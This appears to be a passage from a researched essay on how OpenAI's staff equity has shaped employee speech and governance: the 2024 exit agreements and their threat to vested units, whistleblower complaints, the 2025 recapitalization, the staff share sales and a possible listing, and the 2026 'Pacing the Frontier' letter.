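A contract normally requires each side to give something of value. The simplest objection to OpenAI's exit agreements is that departing employees already owned their vested units, so letting them keep the units gave them nothing in return for their silence. OpenAI could have answered that staff had always held their units on condition that they sign a release when they left. But the Aestas agreement's condition was a release of claims. An employee who offered only that would seem to have met the condition, leaving OpenAI with nothing more to give in return for a promise of silence.

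The dispute would then depend on how broadly OpenAI could interpret the word "acceptable." Courts generally expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, and adding a lifelong ban on criticism to a waiver of lawsuits looks like an abuse of it. The deadline also created a problem for workers aged 40 or over. The contract waived age-discrimination claims, and federal law gives these workers at least 21 days to consider such a waiver, so that part of the release was probably invalid for them.

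Some of OpenAI's terms were ordinary. Employers often ask for a release of claims in return for severance pay, and Bloomberg noted that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone in controlling how people resell private equity. The threat to vested units is the hardest term to defend as ordinary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual."

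Departing employees could not easily have tested any of this. The contract required disputes to go to private arbitration and generally made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Most people signed, according to Vox. Even a doubtful contract could keep them quiet as long as challenging it put millions of dollars at risk.

The May 2024 memo raised the worry that OpenAI might go back on its promise because former staff had given nothing in return. For the ban on criticism, this worry seems overstated, because the exit contract was under California law, which lets one side release the other from an obligation in writing without receiving anything in exchange. However, the memo did not give anyone a right to take part in future tender offers.

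### Would free speech have changed November 2023?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, suggested after the disclosures that Altman's dismissal might have lasted if everyone had been free to speak in November 2023. Many employees signed the letter demanding his return while knowing little about the board's reasons. Former colleagues with first-hand complaints could have given them something to weigh against Altman's account, and the revolt might have slowed if even a few dozen fewer employees had signed early.

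But the people who knew most were not bound by exit agreements. Sutskever and Murati still worked at OpenAI, and the directors had never needed to sign one, yet none of them gave staff a detailed explanation. Former employees with units had money at stake in the pending sale, and some planned to sell, so they had a reason to keep quiet even without an agreement. Their criticism also would not have changed Microsoft's job offer or Thrive's decision to suspend the purchase.

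The statements former staff made once they could speak more freely are some guide. In June 2024, Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Altman kept his job, though the comparison is imperfect because no board was then trying to remove him. Even so, a general charge of this kind would probably not have persuaded hundreds of employees to risk their equity within five days.

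Freer speech by former staff could have made more difference before the dismissal. Directors who heard from them regularly might have relied less on Sutskever's memo and built a stronger case, or learned sooner how little support they had. But the exit contract banned disparagement to "any third party," and a cautious departing employee could not have been sure that the phrase excluded the charity's directors.

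### Attempts to remove the leverage

OpenAI changed its tender rules in June 2024 to give current and former staff the same sales limit and let people at competitors take part, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The company also promised not to enforce forced buyouts at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if staff wanted to sell more than investors would buy, a rule that penalizes leaving the company but not criticizing it. Fortune reported that the looser rules applied to the December 2024 sale and might let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sell any OpenAI equity he held.

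This step addressed exclusion more directly than any earlier one. But it was a company policy, and the Aestas agreement still let the manager decide who could sell. The company could have reversed the policy without a vote by unitholders.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a broader commitment in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its first principle would bar companies from punishing risk-related criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit." That wording covers excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity, but the letter was only a request. The signers also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

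A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public in July. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. One is that OpenAI made employees give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers, and the published exit contract supports this. Another is that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The exit contract fits this allegation less well because it expressly allowed such reports, although the complaint may rest on other agreements. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI and inspect its contracts.

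The SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. Even a successful complaint would mainly protect people who report to the SEC, and a former researcher who publicly criticizes a lab's safety work may have no securities violation to report.

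California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within their company. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. It does not give former staff a general right to criticize a lab in public and still sell their equity.

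The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers. It had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand the current proposals. They also warned that employees can rarely prove that a dismissal was retaliation. A former employee left out of a tender offer would have the same difficulty proving retaliation if the company could choose sellers without giving reasons.

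Giving every vested holder a contractual right to sell in any tender on equal terms would solve more of the problem than these laws, because nobody would have to prove a motive. Without that right, former staff still depend on the company's goodwill for much of their wealth. In Fortune (2026), Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, described "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity, which was still locked up and made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

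## From capped units to ordinary stock, 2024 to 2026

While OpenAI was loosening its rules on who could sell units, it was planning to replace the units. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion. OpenAI reportedly promised them that within two years it would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company legally required to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns. If it missed the deadline, it would have to repay the money with 9 percent interest, according to *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

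Under the 2024 plan, investors and staff would exchange their capped claims for ordinary stock. The nonprofit would give up control and receive a stake reportedly worth about $37.5 billion, or 24 percent of the company. Altman reportedly planned to take billions in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

In April 2025, twelve former employees tried to stop the loss of nonprofit control by asking the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief that Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had filed for them. In it, they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the lab, Fortune reported. Several of them, including Kokotajlo, also signed an open letter against the plan. Any who still held units were arguing against their own financial interest, since they could expect to gain from the removal of the caps.

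In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* (2025) attributes the change to "fierce backlash." But OpenAI still intended to issue ordinary stock, so its opponents did not save the caps.

### What became of the units

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent.

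OpenAI does not say how much of that 47 percent belongs to staff. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI completes its restructuring into a for-profit Big Tech goliath* (2025), an article in an e-commerce newsletter, puts employees' stake at 26 percent and other investors' at 20 percent. If that is right, staff own as much of the company as the Foundation does. They have no comparable say in running it, because only the Foundation can appoint and remove directors. Altman reportedly took no stake.

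OpenAI writes that all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock," so existing PPUs must have become shares. The company has not published the conversion rate, which matters because staff caps varied. If every unit became one share, an employee close to a low cap gained much more than a colleague still far from a high one. If OpenAI gave fewer shares for units near their caps, those employees gave up part of their stake in exchange for having the cap removed.

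Each unit may have converted into about one share, judging by reported prices. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that staff sold units for about $430 each in October 2025 and that each share had a fair market value of about $483 a month later. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of this 12 percent rise to OpenAI owing its nonprofit less in potential future profits.

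Newer grants are probably restricted stock units, which deliver shares as they vest and are common at large private companies. But OpenAI has published no recent grant agreement, and press reports don't use the term reliably. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, applied it to equity that staff had received before December 2022, although OpenAI was granting PPUs in that period. It is also unclear whether the terms of the new stock let OpenAI cancel a departing employee's vested holding, as the old terms did.

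Removing the caps changes an employee's payout only if growth exceeds the old cap. The employee with a $1 million grant and a 20x cap could previously collect no more than $20 million, so growth of up to twentyfold pays the same as before. At hundredfold growth, the same claim is now worth $100 million before dilution, the shrinking of each holder's fraction as the company issues new shares. If dilution cut that fraction by 30 percent, the employee would still have $70 million.

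Removing the cap also changes how this employee should view risk. At $20 million, a capped holder could only lose from an even gamble on doubling or halving the company's value, whereas an uncapped holder would gain on average. Someone who wanted to protect a fortune might still refuse the gamble, but no longer because of a limit on the payoff.

### Who gained the value above the caps

If *V* is the total value of the business and *C* is the most that capped holders could collect, then

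old nonprofit share = max(0, *V* − *C*)

new nonprofit share = 0.26 × *V*

The two are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*. The Foundation does better with stock below that point and would have done better with the old claim above it. OpenAI has never disclosed *C*. The table uses $1 trillion for illustration and does not account for dilution.

| Value of the business | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26 percent |
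|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit therefore gave up much of what it would have received from enormous success in exchange for a share of more ordinary success. Critics object that its claim on the profits from enormous success was its main asset. Shortly before the deal closed, Mowshowitz argued that a transaction at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He reasoned that the company could be worth trillions if AI goes well, and Transformer quotes him as saying "they shouldn't sell it cheap." At the $500 billion valuation, half the company was worth $120 billion more than the nonprofit's 26 percent.

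Other specialists had been less sure. In 2024 Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's program on nonprofit law, inferred from a tax filing that the charity was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. That share alone would have been worth at most $78.5 billion at OpenAI's valuation at the time. Transformer reported that experts' guesses ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Some of the disagreement was over whether the charity should also be paid for giving up control, which became less pressing once it kept control.

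In its defense, OpenAI says the charity now has money it can use. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Under the caps, it might have waited many years to receive any money. The Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and protecting society against the risks of AI. But most of its wealth is still stock in a private company, so spending $25 billion probably means selling about a fifth of its stake at the October 2025 price.

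The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year and, ignoring dilution, would take a $500 billion valuation to roughly $5 trillion. The warrant could return some of the lost upside, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it would deliver. Without that number and *C*, outsiders cannot determine whether the Foundation received a fair price.

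They also cannot assume that hard bargaining produced one. Chan Loui said in 2024 that the directors who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left, and that people generally saw the remaining board as friendly to Altman. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers counseled the board, which approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also negotiated over the deal for about a year before accepting it.

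*Musk v. Altman* also left open whether the charity had lost something it should have kept. OpenAI won the 2026 verdict because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had expired.

The exchange also changed the charity's incentives. When the nonprofit was entitled to profits above the caps, it had little financial reason to care about the current share price. The Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with that price, as the staff's does. The attorneys general tried to limit the effect on safety decisions. Delaware's Kathy Jennings announced that the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. But at closing, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

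### Larger sales and faster vesting

Staff began turning equity into much larger sums of cash before the caps disappeared. In the SoftBank sale of December 2024, each participant could sell up to $10 million of vested equity, Goldman reported. Current employees could sell the full amount, but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. Those who qualified held $2 billion of eligible equity, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy.

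Later sales were several times larger. The amounts for all three sales and the valuations for the last two come from *OpenAI said to buy back $7 billion of employee shares* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site JRJ. The 2024 valuation comes from Goldman.

| Sale | Buyer | Amount sold | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SoftBank | about $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | Outside investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
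| Reported August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

In the latest sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself, five months after raising $122 billion. This removes one of the pressures of November 2023, when Thrive could suspend a staff sale within hours of Altman's dismissal, because in a buyback the company decides whether the purchase goes ahead. A board in a dispute with its chief executive could promise to complete the purchase, provided it controlled the cash and investors had not cut off new funding.

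OpenAI also kept control over gifts of equity. Staff had been unable to donate equity to charity since 2022, although the company had used the option to donate to attract recruits. It reopened donations in November 2025, about 18 months late according to Field's source, and gave staff much less time to decide than the 20 business days required for a tender offer. Employees who give shares away have less to lose from a board decision that lowers the price, so the delay left some of the least profit-minded staff with a larger financial stake in the company than they wanted.

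In December 2025 OpenAI dropped the one-year wait before new employees' equity starts to vest. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributes the change to competition for researchers, which had made losing a recruit a greater risk than paying someone who leaves after six months. An employee with a $1 million grant who left after six months would have kept nothing under the old schedule, but would now keep $125,000 if the grant vests evenly over four years.

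The change makes it easier for staff to leave early, but it also gives nearly all of them vested stock to protect. If a crisis like that of November 2023 happened now, even someone hired the same month could own stock.

The sums are also larger. Stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46 percent of the company's revenue. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, since a few senior researchers may receive far more than everyone else.

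Uncapped staff also have more reason to wait before selling. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the fall of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the share price followed the valuation, the shares of an employee who declined the August buyback gained more than 40 percent on paper within three months. A holder whose units had already reached an old cap would have gained nothing by waiting. JRJ notes that Anthropic's staff sold less in a 2026 offer than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a higher price after a stock market listing.

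### What a listing would change

OpenAI has filed confidentially for an initial public offering, CBS News reported in June 2026 (*OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*). In September, Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The National linked the delay to concern about the pace of AI development (*OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

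OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it expected. Safety may have been a sincere reason to delay the listing, but weaker investor demand was a commercial reason to do so.

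A listing would end OpenAI's near-total control over who can sell equity granted to staff. In a notice on unauthorized transactions, OpenAI (2025) repeated its ban on transfers without its consent and warned that a violation could invalidate the equity. Once shares trade on an exchange, holders can normally sell through a broker without asking the company, so excluding a critic from the next tender offer would no longer be much of a threat.

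Some controls would remain after a public offering. Companies going public usually bar insiders from selling for several months, and employees with inside information face further limits afterward. Employees who left would still forfeit unvested stock. Former employees with fully vested shares, the people OpenAI tried to silence with the 2024 exit agreements, would gain the most freedom.

Public trading would be less welcome for the board, because staff and thousands of outside shareholders would see the cost of a controversial decision in the share price within minutes. But employees could sell on any trading day, so they would no longer share a single deadline as they did in November 2023. A listing would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus, which should reveal more about the terms of staff stock than the company has disclosed so far.

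### Wealthy staff and the call to pace AI

In a letter of July 28, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 330 OpenAI employees among 1,134 signers. The letter is some evidence against the natural worry that uncapped stock will lead staff to resist anything that slows the company's growth.

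They included people with a lot to lose, such as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen, and Achiam, whose stake was worth more than $10 million. Across all companies, 867 signers gave their names. Two years earlier, the four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* had all stayed anonymous.

By that evening, 350 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, or 3.3 percent of the company's staff, compared with 9.8 percent at Anthropic and 1.9 percent at Google, according to a tally in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The percentages rely on LinkedIn headcounts, which put OpenAI's staff at 10,473 and may be too high. Equity alone is unlikely to explain the differences, because Anthropic's employees also hold valuable stock and signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

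Signers also risked little. The letter did not call for any company to slow down immediately, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so signers did not have to defy their employer. Tools that slowed every lab together would hurt OpenAI's valuation less than a pause by OpenAI alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports a more cynical objection, that large labs support safety rules to keep out competitors. If so, the rules could even raise the value of employees' shares.

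The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the labs did not need Washington's help: "They could just stop." For an OpenAI employee, supporting a unilateral pause would be much harder financially than signing the letter, because a pause could delay the listing and lower the price of their stock while rivals continued to grow.
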